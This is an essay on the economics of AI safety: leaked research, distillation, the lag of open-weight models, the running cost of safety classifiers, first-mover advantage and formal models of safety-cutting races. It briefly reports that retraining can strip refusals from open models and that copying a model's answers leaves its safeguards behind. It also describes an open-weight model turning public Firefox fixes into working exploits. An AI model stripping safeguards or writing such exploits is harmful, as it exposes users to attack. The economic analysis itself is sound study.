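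Later evidence points the other way. *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases* (Simon and Prince, 2016) used five years of data from thousands of American facilities in hundreds of industries. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 25% for four equal firms and 20% for five. Each percentage-point drop in the index was associated with nearly 2% less toxic pollution from each facility, so moving from four equal firms to five would correspond to a reduction of almost a tenth.

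That reduction may come from lower output per firm rather than greater care. If five firms share a market that four used to share, each produces a fifth less, and a facility that produces less usually pollutes less. But Simon and Prince found no evidence that competition increased total pollution, which counts against the idea that dividing an industry among more firms makes it pollute more.

Polemis and Stengos (2019), in *Does competition prevent industrial pollution?*, found that in American data on toxic releases, pollution rises with market concentration up to a point and then falls. This might reconcile the results, because a study of one market could find either relationship depending on how concentrated that market was initially.

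A change in output can easily be mistaken for a change in care. *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* examines the electricity market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland after its restructuring in 1999. Producers with enough market power to raise prices by holding back output cut their emissions by about 20% relative to other firms. They did not need to take more care to do this, because they were burning less fuel.

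The available technology also matters. *Corporate Environmental Policy and Product Market Competition* (Grinstein and Larkin, 2021) studies industries that sell through centralised markets, where customers can't tell one producer's goods from another's. Competition there pushes firms to become more efficient, which the paper finds can help or harm the environment. A furnace that needs less fuel is cheaper to run and cleaner, whereas a chimney filter reduces pollution but adds to costs.

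The pollution studies are therefore weak evidence about who pays for safety research. A factory can reduce its emissions by making less or by buying equipment that somebody else designed, and we can't learn much from either about whether a firm with a small market share would have paid for the design.

### Leaked safety findings and leaked capability findings

For AI developers, the effect of a leak also depends on the kind of finding. When a safety finding leaks, rivals can cheaply make their own models less likely to do harm, but the company that paid for the research has gained no advantage and has less reason to pay for more. A leaked capability finding lets rivals catch up at the work customers want done.

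When a laboratory has a smaller lead, careful testing can lose it first place. A laboratory that is six months ahead can test a model for four months and still be the first to release it. If leaks cut its lead to three months, the same four months leave it a month behind. Leaks also make capability research less profitable, so laboratories might do less of it, and if every finding leaked immediately, nobody could gain a lead through research. But for companies that have already built their models and are deciding how long to test them, the main effect of leaks will be the shorter lead.

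Many findings about safety are also useful for other purposes, which makes it hard for developers to publish what they learn about safety and keep the rest secret. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. The method began as work on making AI systems do what people want and later helped turn language models into products that millions of people were willing to use. Trout counts later refinements of this method as the kind of safety work that companies do without much encouragement. He suspects that they do too little exploratory research, such as designing systems that are safe from the start, because they must spend a lot before they know whether it will work, and others can easily copy the result.

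Publishing a safety finding can also help attackers, at least for a while. A security fix shows where the weakness was, so sharing it early protects people who can install it but exposes everyone else. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research institute's work on freely downloadable models, describes a case from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a publicly available Chinese model, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates containing the fixes. The attacks worked against six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

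### What AI companies spend and publish

AI companies publish safety research, although theory might lead us to expect them to rely on one another to do it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Two approaches that academics and non-profits were exploring appeared in none of them. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety accounted for only about 2% of all AI research articles from 2017 to 2022.

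These counts are dated, and a paper can represent a week's work or a year's, but they show that some findings are not worth hiding. A method for testing whether a model will deceive its users may win few customers, so the company loses little by publishing it. Publishing can also attract researchers who want recognition and protect a reputation that the whole industry shares. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results.

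Companies are more careful about publishing findings that give them an advantage. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to wait six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Such delays could also reduce the flow of safety knowledge, since a paper on how to make a model reliable may reveal how the company built it.

Less is known about spending. The main costs are researchers' salaries and computing power, which the same company could use to train its next product. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Trout treats the disbanding as a sign that companies neglect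 research into catastrophic risks. The disbanding fits the theory of fixed costs and free-riding, but a company with a monopoly might also have preferred to use the computing power for something it could sell.

### Staff who move and models that copy models

Employees also take knowledge with them when they change companies. California, where several leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's disbanded team, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning in May 2024. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

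When researchers move between companies, they take both safety and capability findings with them. This may weaken a laboratory's incentive to train safety specialists, who could soon be working for a rival. But some of them move because they prefer the new employer's approach to safety, so laboratories that want to hire them have a reason to take safety seriously.

A competitor can also learn from the product itself. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out what made it work so well. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These accusations come from companies that want to protect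 their products, and outsiders can't easily check them.

Distillation is attractive to developers with little computing power because it lets them copy some of a leader's results without repeating its experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

Safeguards may not be copied along with a model's capabilities. Someone who copies a model's programming skill from its answers has no need to copy its refusals, and the answers don't include the monitoring that the developer runs on its own servers. The leading developer then loses part of its lead to a product with fewer safeguards, and its spending on safety prevents a smaller share of the total harm.

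### How quickly others catch up

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

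| Epoch AI's estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The lag seems to be longer for some abilities than for others, and public tests may understate it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on public tests with scores on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. Public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's May estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months than four.

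Opinions differ on how much the remaining gap matters. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as permanently catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable kinds of work possible. Its author still pays for the strongest model despite cheaper alternatives, and expects open models to stay closest to closed ones in coding.

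The lag reflects more than spillovers, because developers of open-weight models also do original research, and the chips they can buy may speed up or slow down their progress. The lag also doesn't show how far the leading laboratory is ahead of its closest competitor, which is usually another company with a closed model. Still, if a lead over freely available models lasts only about four to eight months, a few months of additional testing can use up most of it.

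Developers of open-weight models give up part of their control over safety when they publish the parameters, because users can retrain a model to stop refusing requests. These developers therefore have less reason to invest in safeguards built into the model, which users can remove.

### The running cost of safeguards

Some AI safety costs grow with use rather than being fixed, because some safeguards use computing power every time someone asks the model a question. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that Constitutional Classifiers, which check questions and answers for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they tested. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such classifiers came close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models.

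This kind of cost grows with sales, so it is the same per answer whether a developer has a tenth of the market or half of it. Market share therefore gives a developer no reason to skip the safeguard, but price competition might. If running the model is a developer's main expense, removing a safeguard that makes up 5% of that expense would allow a price cut of nearly 5%, and customers who never ask about chemical weapons would notice only the lower price. Amodei worried about this because nothing obliged his competitors to keep paying for classifiers.

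Research can reduce the running cost. In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers described a new version that needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the classifier they compared it with, while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary requests. It runs a check that uses little computing power on everything, and a more demanding one on whatever looks suspicious. The saving on each answer is small, so a developer whose models give billions of answers recovers the cost of the research soonest. Because Anthropic published the method, smaller developers could save money with it too, although they would still need people who could make it work on their own models.

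## First-mover advantage and the decision when to release

A developer earns nothing from its product while testing it. If a competitor releases first, the developer may also lose customers permanently. How much testing a company can afford therefore depends partly on the size of the first-mover advantage.

Much of this advantage is business stealing. Suppose two companies would split a market equally if they released on the same day, but the first to release would keep 80% of it if the other came later. Being first then gains a company 30 percentage points of market share, all taken from its rival. If both shorten their tests to release first, they may still split the market equally, but with less safe products.

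### Where the advantage comes from

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the research on pioneering companies and named three main sources of advantage. A pioneer can gain a technological lead, through experience or by winning a patent race. It can buy up scarce resources before anyone else wants them. It can keep its customers because switching to another supplier takes money or effort. But companies that come later also have advantages. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, and they can wait until it is clear what works and what customers want. New technology may give them another way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt.

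*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several possible sources of first-mover advantage in AI. One is data from users, whose questions and corrections show a developer where its model fails, especially on unusual requests that nobody thought to test. A better model attracts more users, who provide more data. Switching costs are another source, because a new AI agent has to learn a customer's habits from scratch. The cost of training the best models is also rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, which favours those already in it.

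The last source of first-mover advantage is AI that speeds up AI research. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that the laboratory with the best models for its own use will develop the next generation faster than its competitors. It can then use that generation to develop the one after, and may eventually be so far ahead that it dominates the market.

Each of these sources of first-mover advantage can be weak. Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data gives little lasting advantage when competitors can get similar data or when more data soon stops improving the product. For example, a chatbot's developer may learn very little from the tenth million complaints about wrong answers, after learning a lot from the first million.

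*Investment and Market Dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) examines when an early lead grows. In its model, competing firms repeatedly invest in lowering their costs or improving their products. As with safety research, a firm with more customers gains more from each improvement. If an improvement costs $50 million and is worth $1 per customer, a company with 60 million customers will invest and one with 40 million won't, so the gap widens.

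The gap can also close if the smaller company can copy the improvement for $30 million. Athey and Schmutzler point out that a lead may not grow when the leader gains less from investment than the firms behind it do, or when firms look far enough ahead. Imitation is an obvious reason the leader might gain less, and leaked findings and distillation both make imitation cheaper in AI.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

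Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, explain why the figures in early studies that seemed to show a large advantage from being first are misleading. In one large database of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. But the database left out companies that had failed, and the survivors described themselves. More than half of them claimed to be pioneers.

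Golder and Tellis instead used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the true pioneers had failed. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), they found that the companies that led their markets early on rarely failed and had almost three times the pioneers' market share. These early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In mainframe computers, Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951, to the US Census Bureau. IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

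Later entrants often won by offering something better. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of freeze-dried coffee, where Maxwell House's Maxim came first but Nestlé found a better position with Taster's Choice. Gillette overtook Star, the pioneer of its razor market, by continuing to innovate.

Fast technical progress seems to make this easier. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examines 36 product categories and finds that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared more about quality. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a similar case in European mobile telephony, where the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share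 and profit when the third generation arrived. It also cites a 2003 study by Boulding and Christen that found pioneers earned lower profits in the long run.

Lieberman himself now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well," though he believes that being first helps in some circumstances. It may help when a product has network effects, meaning that it becomes more valuable as more people use it, as social media does. Researchers still disagree about how to define a market or a first mover, and companies that choose to move first may differ from followers in ways that also affect their success.

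This evidence should make us doubt that a company must release first to survive, but companies act on what they believe. According to UCLA Anderson Review, business schools once routinely taught that companies should be first. A company that overestimates the advantage will cut its testing short even when waiting would have earned it more, which harms both the company and the public.

The historical comparisons also cover much longer periods than the ones AI developers worry about. A company that enters 13 years after the pioneer can use technology that didn't exist when the market began, but a company that enters after three months mostly can't, so it may have little to offer customers to make up for being late.

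### Whether the leader in AI pulls away

Epoch AI found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. No laboratory seems to have turned a temporary lead in capability into a permanent one during that time. This suggests that the feedback loop in AI research is not yet strong, because we would expect a strong one to let one laboratory pull ahead of the others.

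The count doesn't rule out the loop. Korinek and Vipra's argument concerns the models that laboratories use internally, which may be better than those they sell. The loop may also have been weak for most of the period because AI did only a small part of the research. Choi and colleagues cite Google's announcement in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, but that figure is now two years old, and writing code is only one part of research. If several laboratories have equally good AI programmers, all of them will speed up and none will gain on the rest. I think the 17 changes are good evidence that the loop had not yet decided the race, but weak evidence about what it will do once AI does most of the research.

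A developer can also keep its lead in customers after losing its lead in capability. ChatGPT remained the most widely used chatbot through 2025, although competitors' models overtook OpenAI's on various tests. Businesses that build AI models into their own software seem to have switched more readily. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% to 25% since late 2023, while Anthropic's had risen to 32%. First-mover advantage may therefore be stronger for a chatbot that people open out of habit than for a model that programmers can replace by changing a few lines of code.

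### How one firm decides between releasing and testing

Choi and colleagues use a two-period model to show how first-mover advantage affects testing. When there is only one firm, it either releases its technology in the first period or tests it and decides in the second period whether to release. The technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology earns a profit of 1 in each period. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the firm must pay L. Everyone then knows about the danger, so the firm withdraws the product and it does no more harm.

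The expected profit from one period on the market, without any testing, is

Es = (1 − λ) − λL.

If λ = 0.3 and L = 3, the expected payoff from the first period is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so a firm that could sell for only one period would not release. But a technology that turns out to be safe can earn money again in the second period. If that period counts as much as the first (δ = 1 in Choi and colleagues' notation), releasing at once is worth −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5.

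The alternative is to test first. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an unsafe technology with probability β. The firm gives up its first-period sales and releases only if the test finds nothing, so it expects to earn

0.7 − 0.9(1 − β).

This is 0.61 with a test that catches 90% of unsafe technologies, so the firm tests. It is 0.25 with a test that catches only half, so the firm releases at once. The firm is indifferent between testing and releasing at once when the test catches about 78%. A firm without competitors may release an untested product because it learns more from the release than from a poor test. Whether this is best for society depends on how much of the harm the firm must pay for and how much of the benefit goes to its customers.

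### When two firms race

Now suppose there are two identical firms. If both release in the same period, each gets half the market and pays half as much as it would alone if its technology is unsafe. If only one releases in the first period and its technology proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other firm enters later. With no first-mover advantage, k would be one half.

The two technologies may have the same flaws, since AI developers use similar methods and data. The correlation ρ between their safety is 0 if the safety of one is independent of the safety of the other, and 1 if either both are safe or both are unsafe. The probability that both are safe is (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ).

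Assume for now that the test is perfect. An early release then teaches the firms nothing they couldn't learn from testing, and with Es below zero they would earn the most in total if both waited. But the firm that releases alone gains market share later. Choi and colleagues write this gain as

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − 1/2).

The three factors are the weight on the second period, the probability that both technologies are safe, and the extra market share. The safety of the second firm's technology matters because, if it is unsafe, the firm's test reveals this and it never enters, so the first firm would have had the market to itself anyway.

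A firm that releases early while its rival waits changes its profit by Es + Ep. If the rival also releases early, the change is Es/2 + Ep, because the two firms split the expected loss of the first period. A firm therefore has more reason to release early when it expects its rival to do so.

The table shows what each firm earns when λ = 0.3, L = 3 and δ = 1, so that Es is −0.2.

| Correlation ρ | Leader's later share k | Ep | Both test first | Release while rival tests | Test while rival releases | Both release |
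| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

With a leader's share of 60%, each firm earns more by testing whatever the other does, so both test. If the share is 80% and the correlation is 0.5, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects its rival to test, it will test too, because testing earns it 0.40 and releasing earns 0.38. If it expects its rival to release, it will also release, because releasing earns it 0.30 and testing earns 0.22. Both testing and both releasing are therefore equilibria, since neither firm would gain by changing its decision alone. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both release a race driven by the fear of missing out.

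When the technologies are perfectly correlated, a firm earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release and earn 0.25 each, although each would have earned 0.35 if both had tested. The higher correlation makes it more likely that both technologies are safe, and so that the firms will have to compete for customers later. Laboratories that build their models in similar ways may therefore be more tempted to race.

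With a correlation of 0.5, both firms releasing is an equilibrium only if the leader's share is above about 67%, and it is the only equilibrium if the share is above about 84%. An older study of surviving brands, which Golder and Tellis describe, estimated that the second brand in a market gets 71% as much market share as the first. In a market of two, the first would have about 58%, which is too low for both releasing to be an equilibrium here. But if λ were 0.26 instead of 0.3, Es would be −0.04 and a share of 58% would be enough to make both firms release. First-mover advantage is most likely to change the firms' decisions when the expected profit from early release is close to zero.

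Better tests don't necessarily stop the race. In the last row of the table, both firms would release immediately however accurate their tests were. If the tests caught fewer than about 88% of unsafe technologies, releasing immediately would also give the firms the highest total profit, because they would learn so much more from it. With better tests, their total profit would be higher if both waited, but they would still release. A better test makes waiting more valuable, but it doesn't make it any safer for a firm to wait while its rival releases.

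Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom when both firms release early even though their total profit would be highest if neither did. Such a race isn't always bad for society. Suppose customers gain as much from a safe technology as the firms do. With perfect tests and λ = 0.3, society is better off waiting only if its loss from a catastrophe would exceed about 4.7, in the same units as the firm's profit. Below that, the benefit of having the technology a period earlier outweighs the risk. For large catastrophes, waiting is better both for society and for the firms jointly, unless the second period counts for much more than the first.

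*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms that can choose any release date rather than one of two periods. Their products improve with development time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. Each firm wants to release just before the other, so the first release date moves earlier until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second with a better product.

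For example, suppose a product reaches 63% of its best possible quality after a year of development, and future profits lose value at a rate of 25% a year. In Qi's equations, a firm with no competitor releases after 19 months, at 80% of the best possible quality. With two firms, if the first to release gets 60% of the market, both release after about six months, at 41%. If the first gets 80%, both release after less than two months, at 14%.

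The release dates in this model are so early because the first firm keeps its market share no matter how much better the second product is. The history of pioneering firms suggests that customers are less loyal than that. Firms in the model also learn nothing from each other's releases, so competition can only make them release too early.

### When each firm waits for the other

If two firms' technologies have the same flaws, one firm can learn whether its product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. The firm that releases first takes the risk, and the other free-rides on the result. In the model of Choi and colleagues, this can lead both firms to wait even when they would earn more by releasing.

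Suppose λ = 0.35, L = 3 and δ = 1. Suppose also that the technologies are perfectly correlated, the leader would keep 60% of the market, and the test catches 70% of unsafe technologies. Each firm's profit then depends on both decisions as follows.

| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm releases now | 0.125 | −0.01 |
| Firm tests first | 0.26 | 0.057 |

If one firm releases alone, it expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and earn back only 0.39 in the second. Its rival risks nothing, enters only if the technology has proved safe, and expects to earn 0.26. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does. When both wait, each earns 0.057, less than half of the 0.125 each would have earned if both had released.

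Waiting has such a low payoff because the tests are poor and the firms keep the results to themselves. If the technology is unsafe, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the two tests will miss the problem, and one miss is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the firms shared their results and released only when neither test had found a problem, the risk would fall to 9%, the chance that both tests miss it. Each firm's payoff would then be about 0.28, higher than in any of the outcomes in the table. These figures hold only if the tests fail independently, which they might not do if both firms look for the same problems.

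The firms wait longer than would maximize their joint profit, but that profit counts only the part of the harm they pay for, so an earlier release is not necessarily better for society. Suppose again that customers gain as much from a safe technology as the firms do. If the harm to society from a catastrophe is 6, releasing at once is worth 0.5 to society and testing first is worth about 0.2, so the firms' waiting is bad for society too. If the harm is 10, releasing at once leaves society worse off by 0.9 and testing first by about 0.5. The firms' reluctance then prevents some of the harm, although never releasing the technology would be better still.

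First-mover advantage makes firms rush in some situations, but it can also correct this kind of free-riding because it rewards the firm that takes the risk. If the leader's share in the example rises from 60% to 80%, a firm that releases alone earns 0.12 instead of −0.01, so one firm releases and the other watches. Together they earn 0.25, the same as if both had released, since they would learn nothing new from a second release of the same technology.

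A firm may also wait when its rival's technology is completely different from its own. It learns nothing from the rival's release, but if the rival fails and withdraws, it will have the market to itself. Choi and colleagues find that this incentive to wait can keep both firms out of the market when the technology is likely to be unsafe and first-mover advantage is small.

To see which failure is more likely, they set the liability equal to one period's profit and consider only technologies that are more likely than not to be unsafe. If the probability of danger is 55%, a race can occur once the leader's share is above 61%. At 60% danger, the share has to be above 75%. With a smaller advantage, the main problem is that firms wait too long, although they may still race if each expects the other to. Once the danger is above about 73%, the firms agree that nobody should release early, and competition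 makes no difference. These thresholds depend on the liability chosen, but it makes sense that racing gives way to waiting as the danger rises, since a firm that would lose a lot by going first is more willing to let someone else do it.

AI companies are probably most tempted to free-ride on a rival's release when the possible harm is visible and falls on the company that causes it. A developer thinking of letting an agent spend customers' money could wait to see how often a competitor's agent makes expensive mistakes. It would learn much less from waiting about whether its own model might help someone build a weapon, because months without an attack are weak evidence that none will happen.

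### When regulators learn from the pioneer

Regulators can also learn from reviewing the first company's product, which makes approval easier for the next. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that pioneers of new medical devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the American approval process than the companies that followed them with similar devices. She estimated that this delay adds more than 7% to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that early entrants gained an advantage in approval.

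Stern found that approval times for devices had little to do with how novel the technology was, but were considerably shorter when the regulator had published objective guidelines for evaluating that type of device. Part of the pioneer's delay therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator wants, and later companies benefit once the pioneer has helped to settle that question.

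Such a delay makes being first less attractive, which could discourage a race but also useful innovation. Stern found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers in new device markets, as we would expect if the extra cost were harder for them to bear. A pioneer that waits seven months for a regulator to decide what to require also doesn't necessarily make its device any safer.

AI developers can release most models without this kind of approval, so the first to release usually doesn't face a longer review than its followers. If they did need approval, a seven-month delay would be longer than the leads many of them have had. How the delay affected developers' care would depend on what the regulator did with the time and whether developers could improve their models while they waited.

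### What the timing model leaves out

The most important assumption in Choi and colleagues' model is probably that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing its product. In the single-firm example, releasing at once was worth 0.5 because the firm would pay for a catastrophe only once. If it couldn't withdraw an unsafe technology and had to pay again in the second period, releasing at once would be worth −0.4. A company that offers a model through its own servers can switch it off, but one that publishes the model's parameters can't recall the copies. Neither company can undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

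Because it has only two periods, the model also assumes that any danger becomes obvious soon after release. If a problem took years to appear, the first product would seem successful, and the second firm would release its own with the same flaw. Early release would then give the first firm its market share but reveal little about safety.

Firms in the main model divide the market but don't cut prices to win customers. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits slightly whenever both firms are selling. Where first-mover advantage is large, this makes a race to the bottom possible under a wider range of conditions. Where it is smaller, price competition can make firms either more or less likely to wait too long. The model doesn't cover a price war that wipes out most of the profit. Such a war might leave little reason to be first.

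Real companies can also release a product to a few customers before selling it to everyone. In the example where both firms waited, suppose they jointly offered the technology to a tenth of the market in the first period. Their expected loss would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and if the small release revealed any danger as reliably as a full one, they would earn 0.61 in total instead of 0.25. However, a small release may not reveal harm that is very rare or that appears only once millions of people use the product.

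In this model, a firm can learn from testing whether its technology is safe, but it cannot make the technology safer. A firm that finds a problem gives up on the product, whereas a real developer would try to fix it and test again. Releasing early therefore reduces safety more than the model implies, because the developer also loses the chance to fix problems before release. A race in which speed itself makes the product more dangerous requires a different kind of model.

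## Races in which speed is bought with safety

Economists first studied innovation races to understand patents, where going too fast wastes money but doesn't hurt anyone. Models of AI races use much of the same reasoning but also assume that a developer can go faster by giving up some safety.

### Patent races

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several firms trying to make the same discovery, where only the first to succeed earns anything. A firm that spends more is likely to succeed sooner, but no firm knows when the discovery will come.

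Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each year of delay reduces its value by about 10%. A firm that spends 300h² at the start makes the discovery at an average rate of h per year, so a rate of 0.2 means an average wait of five years if it works alone. If its rival's rate is H, the firm expects a profit of

100h/(0.1 + h + H) − 300h².

In equilibrium, each firm chooses a rate of 0.2, spends 12 and expects a profit of 28. One of them makes the discovery after two and a half years on average. If they decided together, each would spend only 5 and expect a profit of 31, though the discovery would take nearly four years on average. Competing firms overspend because part of each firm's gain from spending more is a better chance of beating the other, an effect called business stealing.

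Whether the race is too fast for society depends on how much customers also gain from the discovery. The two competing firms go too fast if the prize is the discovery's whole value, but they work at exactly the efficient speed if customers' gains bring its total value to 300.

In Loury's model, firms pay for their research at the start. When more rivals join, each firm spends less, but the discovery still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the model so that firms keep paying until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more when rivals join, partly because a race that ends sooner costs less to run. In both models, rivals spend more on speed than they would jointly choose.

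Each firm in these models decides only once how much to invest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe later models in which firms watch each other's progress and respond to it, so that a firm may overtake the leader or become discouraged because it is too far behind.

### The same problem in AI

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early account of how such a race could affect AI safety. They argue that testing, security and research into a system's effects on society take money and time that a company could spend on finishing sooner. A company that cuts this spending improves its own expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to make cuts too.

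Askell and colleagues argue that companies might reduce safety until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. A company might even release a system it considers worse than no system at all, if it thinks a rival's would be worse still. The researchers make this argument without a formal model, and say they are analysing a pessimistic case in which arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

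### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

A small invented example, simpler than the published models, shows how the number of competitors can affect safety. Each of N laboratories has the same budget and puts a share x into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its x divided by the sum of all the laboratories' x values. If it wins, its system fails with probability x, so a laboratory that puts 30% of its budget into speed has a 30% chance of failure. The winner earns a prize V if its system works and nothing if it fails.

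If a laboratory's rivals put a total of y into speed, it expects to earn

V(1 − x)·x/(x + y).

More speed raises its chance of winning but lowers the chance that its system works. When all the laboratories are alike, neither effect outweighs the other at

x = (N − 1)/(2N − 1).

In a race between two laboratories, each puts one third of its budget into speed. With three laboratories the share rises to two fifths, and it approaches one half as more join. If the laboratories could decide together, they would put as little as possible into speed, because one of them wins in any case. Two laboratories would then each expect to earn nearly half the prize, rather than the third they each expect in the race.

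Now suppose that a failure also costs every laboratory an amount D, whoever caused it. With two laboratories, the share becomes

x = V/(3V + 2D).

If D is as large as the prize, the laboratories still put 20% of their budgets into speed. Even if D is ten times as large as the prize, they put in about 4%. The table uses a prize of 100 and shows the results for more laboratories.

| Laboratories | Share for speed if failure costs only the prize | Share for speed if failure also costs each laboratory 100 | Expected profit per laboratory in the latter case |
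| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 27% | −9 |
| 10 | 47% | 31% | −24 |

The shared loss makes every laboratory more careful, but adding competitors still makes the winning system more dangerous. This is because the risks a laboratory takes matter only if it wins, and with ten competitors it usually loses.

The example assumes that delay does no harm. If a working system cured diseases, the laboratories and the public would want some speed even without competition, as in the patent race, and competitors' choices would be closer to what is efficient.

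### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a more detailed model. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which avoids disaster with probability equal to that team's s.

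A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a version of this model, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first may not be worth much, or because the disaster may threaten an economy the firm depends on.

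How safe the winner is depends on what the teams know about each other.

If the teams all know one another's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile when es is greater than Δ, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e to prevent it. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

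If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(ne − e + 1). If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. The table shows the average chance of disaster under these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
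| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team can gain at most 1 point by giving up all safety, so skill decides the race when μ is large, but a mediocre team can win by taking risks when μ is small. *Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

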